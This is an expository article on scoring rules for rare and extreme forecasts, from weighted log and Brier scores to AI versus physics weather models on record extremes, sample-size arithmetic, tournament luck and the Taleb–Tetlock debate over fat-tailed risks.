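Amisano and Giacomini proposed in 2007 to multiply the log score by a weight that depends on the outcome, as described in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (Holzmann and Klar, 2017). Forecasters could then improve their expected scores by moving probability into the region of interest, as they can with the weighted Brier score.

In 2011 Diks and colleagues proposed a proper alternative, the censored likelihood score. If the outcome falls in the region of interest, the forecaster gets the ordinary log score, based on the probability density at that outcome. If it falls outside the region, the score is minus the logarithm of the total probability the forecaster gave to outcomes outside it. A forecaster who gives floods a 50% chance gets a penalty of 0.69 on each day without a flood, while one who gives them a 1% chance gets a penalty of 0.01. The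 exact rainfall on those days doesn't affect the score.

Diks and colleagues also proposed a conditional likelihood score, which depends only on how a forecaster divides probability within the region. Holzmann and Klar point out that the total probability assigned to the region doesn't affect the score. Two forecasters who agree on how bad a flood would be get the same score even if one puts the chance of a flood at 0.1% and the other at 10%. The score can therefore compare estimates of how severe a disaster would be, but not of how likely it is.

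Holzmann and Klar argue that someone concerned only with a particular range of outcomes, such as disasters, has no reason to care how well a forecast does elsewhere. But if a score counts only that range, forecasters have no incentive to be careful about anything outside it, which is also the drawback of scores that count only some decision thresholds. Lerch and colleagues suggest weights that rise gradually instead of jumping from zero to one.

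### When the forecast is a single number

Many forecasts give one number, such as 25 mm of rain, and no probabilities. Lerch and colleagues saw no obvious way to emphasize extremes when scoring such forecasts without creating the dilemma. Taggart found one by splitting ordinary scores into parts. For forecasts of the average, the squared error splits into one part for low values and one for high values. Forecasters can't improve their expected score on either part by misreporting.

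If x is the forecast, y the outcome and a the level where high values begin, the part for high values is:

| | Outcome above a | Outcome at or below a |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast above a | (x − y)² | (x − a)² + 2(x − a)(a − y) |
| Forecast at or below a | (y − a)² | 0 |

When a is 20 mm, the penalty is 25 for forecasting 15 mm when 25 mm falls, and 75 for forecasting 25 mm when 15 mm falls. The score therefore penalizes the false alarm three times as much as a miss of the same size. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* that this may not suit users for whom a miss is worse.

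Taggart shows that the score adds up the regret of hypothetical investors who each buy something at a fixed price if its forecast value is higher. An investor who pays 22 for something worth 15 has a regret of 7, while one who passes up something worth 25 at the same price has a regret of only 3. In the upper range, false alarms lead investors to pay far more than the true value, while misses only make them forgo smaller gains.

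Users who are harmed far more by underestimates than by overestimates should ask for a high quantile instead of the average. For rainfall, this could be the amount that has a 1% chance of being exceeded. The standard score for that quantile gives a penalty of 0.99 for every millimeter of underestimate and 0.01 for every millimeter of overestimate. Taggart's method can also restrict this score to heavy rain. The evaluator replaces any forecast or outcome below 20 mm with 20 mm and then applies the same penalties.

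These scores can pick up differences that are lost in an overall average. In one of Taggart's simulations, two systems had almost the same mean squared error, 4.14 and 4.02, but their errors in the upper range were 3.53 and 1.36. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) describes a real comparison in which meteorologists predicted temperature extremes better than automated guidance did, as measured by a weighted squared error.

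### Which weather models predict records best?

Researchers who compare AI weather models with traditional physics-based ones have recently disagreed about which method to use. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts for 2020 on the occasions when heat, cold or wind broke a local record. The main physics model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, had smaller errors than the AI models at almost every lead time. Zhang and colleagues recognized the forecaster's dilemma, repeated the test on occasions when the forecast itself exceeded the record, and got the same result.

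Biegert and colleagues, who include Zhang, then compared the physics model with three AI models on weather from 2022, using several scores. The physics model again did best when only observed records counted. Under Taggart's score it did worse than all three AI models at longer lead times. The number of heat records that each model forecast helps to explain the reversal:

| For every 100 heat records that occurred | Physics model | Aurora (AI) |
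|---|---|---|
| Records forecast | 152 | 38 |
| Correct forecasts | 53 | 27 |
| False alarms | 99 | 11 |
| Misses | 47 | 73 |

A test that uses only observed records counts the physics model's 26 extra hits but not its 88 extra false alarms. Taggart's score counts both, but penalizes false alarms more than misses. Neither settles which model is more useful. Someone who had to take these forecasts at face value would do better with the physics model if a miss was more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm, and with Aurora otherwise. Aurora forecasts fewer records, but a user could correct for this by preparing whenever it forecasts a near-record. Biegert and colleagues found that the models contained similar information about extremes and differed mostly in calibration.

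The difficulty arises partly because the models were forecasting different things. Developers usually train AI models of this kind to minimize squared or absolute error, so their forecasts stay near the middle of the possible outcomes, which is rarely a record. The physics model produces one possible course of the weather, which sometimes includes a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoided this mismatch by comparing systems that run many forecasts at once and so give probabilities. For record heat three days ahead, two AI systems improved on the physics system's Brier score by 24% and 21%. They also did better on the threshold-weighted CRPS.

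The advantage depends on which data are treated as the truth. The improvements at three days were 10% and 7% when the forecasts were checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. But the physics system had the better Brier score for records at that lead time when they were checked against another common reconstruction of past weather.

Wessel and colleagues also tested a statistically corrected version of the physics system. Between 9% and 16% of observed heat records were hotter than its range of forecasts, compared with 39% to 45% for the uncorrected system and 9% to 17% for the better AI system. The corrected system looks as good as the AI system on this measure, which considers only the occasions when a record was broken. But only about 72 records occurred for every 100 that its probabilities implied, compared with about 97 for the AI system. The Brier score, which also counts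 the days without records, improved by only 14% for the corrected system, compared with 24% for the AI system.

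## How many forecasts does it take to tell who is right about rare events?

A ranking of forecasters can be wrong because the score weights errors unsuitably or because too few outcomes have been observed. More data fixes only the second problem. Suppose the true chance of disaster is 1%, forecaster A says 0.1%, and forecaster B says 3%. A has the better expected Brier score, and asking more questions would only make A's lead more certain. If a third forecaster says exactly 1%, every strictly proper rule gives that forecaster the best expected score, but it may take thousands of questions for the observed scores to show it.

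### The arithmetic for a 1% risk

Subtract the accurate forecaster's score from A's on each question. A positive gap favors the accurate forecaster.

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Gap if nothing happens | −0.000099 | −0.00905 |
| Gap if disaster strikes | 0.017901 | 2.30259 |
| Average gap | 0.000081 | 0.01407 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.00179 | 0.2300 |
| Questions until the average gap is two standard errors | about 1,960 | about 1,070 |

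The average gap is 99% of the first row plus 1% of the second. Since the gap takes only two values, its standard deviation is the distance between them times √(0.01 × 0.99), or 0.0995. For the Brier score that makes 0.018 × 0.0995 = 0.00179, which is 22 times the average gap. Averaging over n independent questions divides the standard deviation by √n, and the result is the standard error. The average gap equals two standard errors when:

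n = (2 × standard deviation / average gap)²

In *Foresight Arena*, a design for a forecasting contest between AI systems, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) derive the general formula for the standard deviation of the gap between two forecasts' Brier scores on a question. It is twice the distance between the forecasts, times √(p(1 − p)), where p is the true chance of the event.

With 1,960 questions, the observed Brier gap would reach two standard errors only about half the time. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov instead ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive. By that standard, distinguishing A from the accurate forecaster takes about 3,000 questions with the Brier score and 1,650 with the log score. Their example needs only about 350, because its events have an even chance of happening and its average gap is 0.02, nearly 250 times as large as the gap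 here.

Over 100 questions, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that no disaster happens at all. A then has the better score under every strictly proper rule. Discarding the quiet questions would be no help, since forecasters would then do best by exaggerating. The chance that A comes out ahead falls slowly, and with the Brier score it even rises at first:

| Independent questions | Chance that A has the better Brier score | Chance that A has the better log score |
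|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 40% | 13% |
| 500 | 12% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 7% | 1% |

A has the better Brier score whenever disasters occur on fewer than 0.55% of questions, halfway between the two forecasts. A therefore falls behind if there is one disaster in 100 questions, but not if there is one in 200. Under the log score, the dividing line is 0.39%. The log score needs fewer questions because this line is further below the true rate of 1%, so the observed rate is less likely to fall below it by chance.

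The number of disasters matters more than the number of questions. An evaluator needs to see about 11 disasters with the log score, or 20 with the Brier score, to detect that a forecaster understates a small risk tenfold, however rare the disasters are. If the true chance is 0.1% and the forecaster says 0.01%, that takes about 10,800 questions with the log score or 19,700 with the Brier score.

Overstating a risk is easier to detect than understating it. Separating B, who said 3%, from the accurate forecaster takes only about 400 questions with the Brier score and 580 with the log score, even though B was wrong by a factor of three and A by a factor of ten. B scores slightly worse than the accurate forecaster every time the event doesn't happen, while A scores worse only when it does.

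### Questions that share a cause

These counts apply only if the questions are independent. A thousand questions about whether particular banks will fail this year amount to fewer than a thousand separate tests, because one financial crisis could make many of the banks fail together.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. They apply it to the share of states that a forecaster calls correctly, but it works equally well for score gaps. Suppose there are N questions in each of T years, any two questions in the same year have a correlation of ρ, and different years are independent. If σ² is the variance on one question, then:

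Variance of the average = σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Adding questions within a year shrinks the first term but not the second. The N questions provide only as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ.

With rare events, even a correlation that looks negligible can greatly increase the amount of data needed to tell who is right. If each bank has a 1% chance of failing, a correlation of 0.01 means that one failure raises the chance of any other from 1% to about 2%. A thousand such questions a year are then worth about 91 independent ones, and telling A from the accurate forecaster would take about 12 years with the log score and 22 with the Brier score. Even with a million questions a year, it would still take about 11 and 20 years.

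Grimmer and colleagues also simulated thousands of years of US elections, treating the 2020 model from the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight as the truth. They then compared its record with those of four rival forecasts. Each election supplied 51 results, from the states and the District of Columbia, but it still took 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years, for the true model's Brier score to be reliably better than each rival's. When the forecasts were judged by their squared error on the national electoral vote, it took between 116 and 2,116 years. Grimmer and colleagues regard these figures as underestimates because real voters and polls change.

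Evaluators can at least avoid overstating their certainty. The standard Diebold-Mariano test divides the average gap between two forecasters' scores by its standard error. Lerch and colleagues describe versions for forecasts whose periods overlap, such as year-ahead forecasts issued every quarter. These versions include the covariances between nearby gaps in the variance estimate. Estimating those covariances requires a long enough record, and a record without a crisis contains little information about how disasters cluster.

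### What clipping hides

Evaluators who use the log score often clip extreme forecasts, for instance to between 1% and 99%, so that one confident mistake can't produce an infinite penalty. A 1% floor raises A's forecast from 0.1% to 1%. A and the accurate forecaster then get identical scores on every question, so adding more questions can't show which of them is right.

Setting a floor on forecast probabilities hides part of the difference between forecasters. If the floor is 0.5%, the evaluator grades A as if A had said 0.5%, and the number of questions needed rises from about 1,070 to 5,100.

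Without a floor, however, a single disaster that a forecaster had called impossible would decide the ranking. One compromise is to set the floor well below the smallest probability that would affect a decision. A floor of 0.01% limits the penalty on any question to 9.2 and doesn't change the comparison between forecasts of 0.1% and 1%.

### Is the plain log score the best test?

Lerch and colleagues argue that weighted scores usually don't help to get more out of scarce data about extremes, though they seem a natural way to do so and *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) reports that they have become common. Their argument is based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about choosing between two fully specified hypotheses.

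Suppose one of two forecasters is exactly right. The likelihood ratio is the product of the probabilities that one forecaster gave to the outcomes that occurred, divided by the same product for the other. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same rate of false positives has a better chance of detecting the truth than one that compares this ratio with a cutoff. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the forecasters' total log scores. Putting extra weight on some outcomes changes that difference, so weighting can reduce the chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) but not increase it.

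Lerch and colleagues checked this by simulation. They drew data from a normal distribution and compared that distribution with a fatter-tailed one, choosing sample sizes so that about five observations were expected in the region of interest. When that region was far out in the tail, the plain log score had much more power than any of the weighted scores.

The lemma also shows that an evaluator needs fewer questions when assuming that one of the forecasts is exactly right. If the chance of disaster must be either 0.1% or 1%, then 300 independent questions are enough. The evaluator chooses the higher figure after two or more disasters, which would occur 80% of the time if the chance were 1%, but less than 4% of the time if it were 0.1%. The earlier figure of 1,650 questions was for the harder task of deciding which forecast has the better expected score when the true chance could be anything.

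(In this example the Brier score would do just as well as the log score if the evaluator could move the cutoff, because both depend only on the number of disasters. The log score's advantage appears when forecasts vary from question to question.)

Lerch and colleagues ran a second set of simulations in which neither forecaster was right. They drew 100 observations from a fat-tailed distribution. One forecaster reported an equal mixture of that distribution and a normal one, and the other reported the normal one. The first is closer to the truth and has a better expected score under every proper rule. Yet as the region of interest moved further into the tail, the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood score increasingly favored the second. When no observation falls in the region, these scores depend only on how much probability each forecaster put there, and the forecaster who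 put less there scores better.

A gained from the same effect over 100 quiet questions. Lerch and colleagues note that plain scores avoid this effect, which is true for quantities like rainfall, where ordinary days provide evidence about the whole distribution. A yes-or-no question about a disaster has no such days, so a plain score is just as vulnerable. Even with rainfall, the evidence from ordinary days helps only if the forecaster who describes them well also describes the extremes well.

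Holzmann and Klar reply that this last condition doesn't hold for weighted scores, because their users don't care how a forecast performs outside the region of interest. Each hypothesis then allows any shape of distribution outside that region, so neither is fully specified and the original lemma doesn't apply. They prove that the censored likelihood score gives the most powerful test among weighted scores that ignore that shape. This test also has the best worst-case power among all tests.

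In one of their simulations, the true distribution was normal, one forecast was wrong only below zero, and the other was wrong by the same amount only above zero. Plain scores ranked each forecast first about equally often because the two were equally bad overall. Scores that counted only positive values identified the forecast that was right above zero, although the conditional likelihood score could no longer do so when few observations remained in the region.

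Holzmann and Klar found the same thing when they compared a symmetric model with a skewed one on about six years of daily returns on Deutsche Bank shares. The plain log score showed no real difference between the models (0.4 standard errors). The censored score favored the skewed model by 2.4 standard errors on days when the shares lost at least 1%, and the symmetric model by 1.9 on days when they rose.

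Such losses occurred on 30% of the 1,525 days, so the test included more than 450 of them. This supports weighted scores for regions with plenty of data, but it doesn't answer the objection about regions with almost none. *Localising Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (De Punder, Diks and colleagues, 2023) later presented a general method for focusing a score on a region while keeping it strictly proper, but no such method can add observations of disasters that haven't happened.

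### Why the best forecasters may not win

Luck matters more when hundreds of forecasters are compared at once. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a tournament with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. The contestants' typical error in estimating those probabilities ranged from zero for the best to 30 percentage points for the worst. The Brier score was good at comparing any two contestants. For example, a contestant with a typical error of 10 points beat one with a typical error of 15 points 78% of the time.

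But the tournament's winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The top contestants all made nearly the same forecasts, so together they had about the same chance of winning as a single entry. Less accurate contestants' forecasts varied more, and a few were lucky enough to miss mostly in the direction of what happened.

Aldous gives an example with 100 events that each have a 50% chance of happening. Forecasters are scored by their total squared error, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 25. A contestant who picks 40% or 60% at random for each event has an expected score of 26 but about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. If a hundred such contestants enter, at least one of them will almost certainly do so.

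The result depends on the model. When even the best contestants had typical errors of 15 points, the most accurate were again the most likely to win, though by a smaller margin than one might expect. Aldous also assumed that contestants err independently, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. He quotes research suggesting that real winners are not just lucky. "Superforecasters", chosen for their results in one year's tournament, stayed highly accurate over hundreds of later questions.

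None of Aldous's questions had a true probability below 5%. In a tournament of 100 independent questions about 1% risks, a contestant who answers 0% to every question will come first or tie for first 37% of the time. With 300 contestants, at least one may well answer this way.

### An index for warnings of rare events

Meteorologists face a related difficulty with yes-or-no warnings. As they raise the amount of rain that counts as an extreme event, the share of events that forecasters catch usually falls towards zero, and so does the share of quiet occasions with a false alarm. Most measures built from these shares end up at a trivial value for every forecasting system. To avoid this, Ferro and Stephenson (2011), in *Extremal Dependence Indices*, measure how quickly performance declines as events become rarer. If H is the share of events that forecasters warned about and F is the share of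 non-events with a false alarm, their extremal dependence index is:

EDI = (ln F − ln H) / (ln F + ln H)

Random warnings have H equal to F and an index of 0, and the maximum is 1. A second version, SEDI, adds terms in 1 − F and 1 − H so that swapping the labels "event" and "non-event" makes no difference. Both indices depend only on H and F, so a run of unusually wet years doesn't change them unless the forecasts get better or worse.

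Ferro and Stephenson applied the index to 6,266 six-hour rainfall forecasts for Eskdalemuir in Scotland. For the heaviest rain, it settled near two thirds. If it stayed there for still rarer events, the share of events correctly forecast would fall by about 37% each time events became ten times rarer, compared with 90% for random warnings.

SEDI measures the quality of warnings rather than probabilities, and it ignores the losses from misses and false alarms. Evaluators should first adjust the threshold for warning so that there are as many warnings as events, which means that SEDI describes what a system could achieve rather than the warnings it issued. Its limit as events become rarer also ignores constant factors, so two systems approach the same value even if one catches twice as many events as the other at every level of rarity. SEDI is undefined if there are no hits, no misses or no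 false alarms, which is common in small samples of rare events.

Even with a stable limit, the estimate can be imprecise. Suppose ten events occur in 1,000 forecasts, and a system issues ten warnings, four of them correct. Its index is 0.70, but the standard error by Ferro and Stephenson's formula is 0.12, so a range of two standard errors on either side runs from about 0.45 to 0.94.

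## What if the size of the harm is unknown too?

The examples so far have given every disaster a fixed size, such as a loss of 200 that a precaution costing 1 would prevent. But real disasters vary in size. A 1% chance of war could refer to a war that kills 200 people or one that kills millions. Some critics therefore object not only to the Brier score's weights but also to grading yes-or-no forecasts at all when losses have no clear upper limit.

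The best-known of these critics is Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events. His main opponent is Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the superforecasters. The two started out as co-authors. *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) separates "binary" forecasts, which have two possible outcomes, from "vanilla" exposures, where the gain or loss can take many values. In one of its examples, the First World War, a few observers saw that the great powers might fight, but almost nobody foresaw that the war would kill some 20 million people.

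### The trader who bet on a fall

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2020) retells a story from one of his books. A manager asks a trader whether the market will go up or down, and the trader confidently answers "up". The manager gets angry after discovering that the trader's positions will make money only if the market falls.

The trader's forecast and bet are consistent. Suppose the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% and a 10% chance of falling by 15%. The best forecast is a 90% chance of a rise, but the average change is 0.9 − 1.5, or −0.6%, so the best bet is on a fall. Someone who always gave that forecast and bought shares because of it would have a good Brier score (0.09 on average) but lose money.

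Taleb gives the real example of Morgan Stanley, which tried to protect itself in 2007 against a collapse in real estate. Its positions would make money if prices fell moderately but lose money if they fell severely. The bank lost $10 billion even though it was right that prices would fall.

He also describes a fund that earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the size of that day's price move. In a week with five moves of 1 and two days with no move, the fund earns 2. In a week with one move of 5 and six days with no move, it loses 18. The average daily move is 0.71 in both weeks, so a forecast that the average would stay below 1 is correct both times.

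### How much harm lies beyond the line

A yes-or-no question about a disaster draws a line, such as a war that kills more than a million people. Call the line K and the size of the harm X. The forecast gives P(X > K), the probability of crossing the line, and it is tempting to multiply this by K to get the expected harm. But events that cross the line usually go past it. The expected harm from all of them is:

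K × P(X > K) + ∫_K^∞ P(X > x) dx

The first term counts a harm of K for every event that crosses the threshold. The integral adds the harm above K, using the probability that the harm reaches each higher level.

The size of the excess depends on how quickly these probabilities fall. In a power law with exponent a, they fall as:

P(X > x) = P(X > K) × (K/x)^a

The integral is then K × P(X > K)/(a − 1), provided that a is greater than 1. Adding the first term gives:

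Expected harm beyond the line = K × P(X > K) × a/(a − 1)

The true figure is therefore a/(a − 1) times "probability times loss at the line".

| Exponent a | True expected harm as a multiple of probability × K | Share of that harm from events over 100 times K |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 2 | 1% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 10% |
| 1.15 | 7.7 | 50% |
| 1 or less | infinite | not defined |

Distributions near the bottom of the table have fat tails, meaning that very large events are common enough to dominate the average. An exponent of about 1.16 corresponds to the "80/20" pattern Pareto found in Italy, where a fifth of the people owned four fifths of the land. But with a normal distribution, the multiple shrinks towards 1 as the line moves outward, from about 1.4 when one case in ten exceeds the line to 1.06 when one in 10,000 does.

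Suppose the chance of a war that kills more than a million people is 1% a year. Multiplying that chance by one million deaths gives 10,000 deaths a year. The true expected toll is 15,000 a year if the exponent is 3 and about 77,000 if it is 1.15. The correct yes-or-no forecast is 1% in both cases, so it gets the same expected score under any given scoring rule.

The difference can change a decision. Suppose a precaution costs 1 and the line is at a loss of 50. Anyone who treats 50 as the whole loss will take the precaution only if the risk is above 2%, and so will ignore a 1% risk. With an exponent of 3, the average loss beyond the line is 75 and the threshold falls to 1.3%, so ignoring the 1% risk is still correct. With an exponent of 1.15, the average loss is 383 and the threshold is 0.26%, so the precaution is worth taking.

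Expected harm can't be infinite when there is a limit to what can be lost. Taleb acknowledges that the number of victims of a catastrophe has a ceiling, but says that analysts treat the number as unlimited in practice because the ceiling is so remote. With a line at a million deaths and a ceiling of 8 billion, roughly the world's population, the multiple is about 10 for an exponent of 1 and 178 for an exponent of 0.5. The multiple therefore depends heavily on an exponent that nobody knows exactly.

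Taleb also shows that the probability and the expected harm can move in opposite directions. He uses the lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a normal curve, and increases its spread while keeping the average the same:

| Spread (σ) | Chance of a year with above-average harm | Share of all harm that falls in such years | Average harm in such a year, as a multiple of the overall average |
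|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 69% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 16% | 84% | 5.3 |
| 4 | 2% | 98% | 43 |

As bad years became rarer, they would account for more and more of the harm, but someone who followed only the probability would conclude that the danger was fading.

Taleb uses the same calculation to challenge the well-known psychological finding that people overestimate small probabilities. He argues that when researchers ask about floods or botulism, people may consider severity as well as frequency. With the 80/20 exponent, a person who inflated a probability sevenfold to allow for severity would get the expected harm about right. A proper scoring rule would still penalize that answer, and it should, because a reader who knew how severe such events are would count the severity twice.

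### From collaboration to quarrel

*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes the two as agreeing in 2013 that nobody had worked out how to test probabilities between 0.00000001% and 1% in a tournament, and that nobody would live long enough to see the results. They also warned that a yes-or-no question can hide how tail risks escalate.

They also agreed that people can get good at yes-or-no forecasts. In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb writes that tournaments with quick feedback can teach this skill, but that trying to improve it may leave people oblivious to open-ended losses. He considers prediction markets suitable for elections and sports but questionable for revolutions and financial crashes. Each error in a yes-or-no forecast has a maximum size, so no single outcome can change a long record much, whereas with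 fat tails one outcome can be as large as all the others together.

The collaboration broke down over what to do about such risks. In posts on Twitter in 2020, Tetlock said that he had invited Taleb to help design tournaments sensitive to tail risks. He argued that society can't prepare for every threat, and that people who refuse to put probabilities on tail risks can't set sensible priorities. He placed events on a scale from predictable white swans to Taleb's unpredictable black swans, and said that superforecasters become scarcer as events get closer to the black end.

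The dispute moved into a journal during the COVID-19 pandemic. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, cited an estimate that the exponent for pandemic deaths is below 1. With an exponent that low, the average death toll from past pandemics never settles, however long the record. Even with an exponent of about 1.13, they say, an average would need 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. Their rule of thumb is to treat anything with an exponent of 2.5 or less as unforecastable in practice. Cirillo repeats this rule in his contribution to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field.

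They also explain how contagion produces fat tails. The number of infections grows exponentially, so small differences in the growth rate lead to large differences in the toll. If r is the total growth over some period and follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, the chance that the toll e^r exceeds x is the chance that r exceeds ln x, which is x^(−λ), a power law with exponent λ.

Taleb and colleagues conclude that governments should act early against such threats instead of waiting for better data, much as the Netherlands builds its dikes for extreme sea levels, not average ones. They accept that there are "frivolous risk claims", and limit the argument to processes that multiply and threaten whole systems. They also accept that the Brier score suits yes-or-no events, but consider these events "essentially useless" for managing risk. In a footnote, they call superforecasting a "masquerade"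 and say that it is "simply wrong" to assess tails through tournaments instead of with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the shape of a tail from the largest observations and extrapolates from it.

### Accuracy and alarms

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that their tournaments were never meant to assess tails. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had sponsored them to improve analysts' answers to questions that would resolve soon. The organizers chose questions whose probabilities experts put between 10% and 90%, such as whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013, and avoided questions that almost everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people the next day. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the program's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower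 than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

Tetlock and colleagues mainly argue that forecasting and deciding when to raise the alarm are separate jobs. Forecasters try to distinguish real threats from false ones, and policymakers decide how many false alarms they will accept to avoid missing a real threat. The paper illustrates this with a standard model in which each occasion produces a warning signal of varying strength, and signals before real events are stronger on average than the others. Based on the tournaments, Tetlock and colleagues roughly estimate this difference at one standard deviation for superforecasters and half of one for ordinary forecasters.

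| Share of real events that trigger an alarm | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

(The model actually implies 69% in the second row, not the published 67%.)

Better forecasters offer a better trade-off between misses and false alarms at every level of caution, but to catch 99% of events, even they must raise the alarm on 90% of the occasions when nothing happens. The value of their skill depends on the stakes. Suppose the same skill carried over to a disaster with a 1% chance of happening on each occasion, and a precaution costing 1 would prevent a loss of 200. Over 10,000 occasions, taking the precaution every time would cost 10,000. Taking it only after an alarm, with the alarm level set to minimize the total cost, including losses from misses, would cost about 8,120 with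 superforecasters and 9,750 with ordinary forecasters.

If the loss is 2,000, even the superforecasters reduce the cost only to about 9,985. Almost any signal then justifies the precaution, so better forecasts save very little. That supports Taleb's advice to act without waiting for better forecasts when a precaution is cheap and the possible loss is huge. But it doesn't show which precautions are cheap enough, and Tetlock and colleagues think we can't answer that without probabilities.

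They point out that someone can invent a story of systemic disaster about almost any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider particle accelerator. If every such story justified a ban, anyone with a vivid imagination could block a technology. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by excluding frivolous claims, but calling a claim frivolous means judging it too improbable to act on. Tetlock therefore thinks their precautions rest on unstated probability judgments, and that it would be better to state and test those judgments. He asks what a prudent US president would have done in fall 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

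The argument is convincing but incomplete. Taleb restricts it to systemic processes that multiply, which rules out many scenarios without any estimate of their probability. Car accidents, for example, don't qualify because they aren't contagious. But the restriction doesn't rank the threats that remain, and society doesn't have the resources to take every possible precaution against all of them.

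Tetlock and colleagues also concede that there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefits of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and say that neither side knows how quickly. Nobody had tested whether superforecasters could adapt to tail risks. For work on tails, they recommend asking for whole probability distributions and using scores suited to the decision-maker's aims, such as the log score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock likewise say in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that existing tournaments can track short-run events that might precede a catastrophe, but that the larger task needs a new kind of tournament.

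### Taleb's answer

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) reject the suggestion that the two approaches are complementary, and say that the 2013 paper claimed the exact opposite. They write expected harm as the sum given earlier, probability times loss at the line plus an integral, and stress that the integral can be the larger part. The probability cannot exceed 1, while the harm may have no practical maximum. They conclude that being good at predicting the probability "provides no information" about the expected harm.

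That claim is too strong. For a given exponent, expected harm beyond the line is proportional to the probability of crossing it, so someone who understates the probability tenfold also understates the harm tenfold. The probability can mislead if the tail changes at the same time, as it does in the lognormal example. In that case the probability alone is an incomplete forecast, but a decision-maker still needs it.

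The reply also contains a new result on the size of event that corresponds to a given probability. Under a power law with exponent a, that size is proportional to P^(−1/a), where P is the probability. Understating the probability tenfold makes the corresponding event 7.4 times as large if the exponent is 1.15, and 100 times as large if it is 0.5. Taleb and colleagues show that even modest uncertainty about the probability can make the average error in size infinite.

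The infinity arises because their model of the uncertainty allows probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, which correspond to arbitrarily large events. If a forecaster can confine the probability to between 0.5% and 2%, the sizes at the two ends differ by a factor of only 3.3 when the exponent is 1.15. The result also involves working out a size from a probability, whereas tournament forecasters are given the size and estimate the probability, so their errors in the probability don't turn into much larger errors in the size.

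Taleb and colleagues end by asking whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make any practical difference. In the cost-loss model, the change matters only to people with decision thresholds between 15% and 17%, and each of them saves at most 2% of the loss they face. That is negligible for most people, but a shipping insurer in that range with $10 billion at stake could save up to $200 million.

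Tetlock and colleagues asked Taleb to publish the results of his investment strategies against tail risk. Taleb and colleagues replied that a single track record proves nothing about a mathematical claim, and asked why people who forecast so well weren't rich.

### Is the question at fault, or the score?

Most of Taleb's examples show a problem with the question being forecast rather than with the scoring rule. The trader, Morgan Stanley and the two kinds of war would be just as troublesome under the log score or any other proper rule, because a score can only reward knowledge that bears on the question asked.

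But the question is easy to improve. The integral in Taleb's own formula consists entirely of yes-or-no probabilities, one for each level of harm. Taleb objects that it would take an infinite series of bets to reproduce an open-ended loss. That matters to a trader who needs an exact hedge, but a few well-spaced questions can reveal a good deal about a tail. In the example of a 1% annual chance of a war with more than a million deaths, the correct answers would be:

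| Question: will a war kill more than ... | Exponent 3 | Exponent 1.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million people? | 1% | 1% |
| 10 million people? | 0.001% | 0.07% |
| 100 million people? | 0.000001% | 0.005% |

The second question clearly separates the two cases, but the problem with the score returns because the answers are now tiny probabilities. Suppose the true exponent is 1.15 and a forecaster answers as if it were 3, understating the expected toll fivefold. Their excess Brier score over all three questions is about 0.0000005, the same as for saying 50.07% when the true chance is 50%. Forecaster A's penalty for saying 0.1% instead of 1% was about 165 times as large. Under the log score, A's penalty was only five times as large as this forecaster's.

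The continuous ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over every level of harm, gives more weight to the higher levels because they cover a wider range of deaths. Even so, this forecaster's penalty would be only about 33 deaths a year, although their expected toll is 62,000 too low.

Tetlock and colleagues describe Brier scoring as "value-neutral". It is neutral in that it doesn't tell anyone when to raise an alarm, but weighting all probability thresholds equally is still a judgment about which errors matter. That judgment is fairly harmless for questions with probabilities between 10% and 90%. On the lower rows of a table like this one, it lets a forecaster ignore the largest disasters with almost no loss of score.

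A better scoring rule wouldn't supply the missing evidence. If the exponent is 1.15, a war that kills more than 10 million people would occur about once in 1,400 years, so Taleb and Tetlock's remark about lifespans applies to every scoring rule. Forecasters would have to rely on other evidence, such as the sizes of past wars, which extreme value theory uses.

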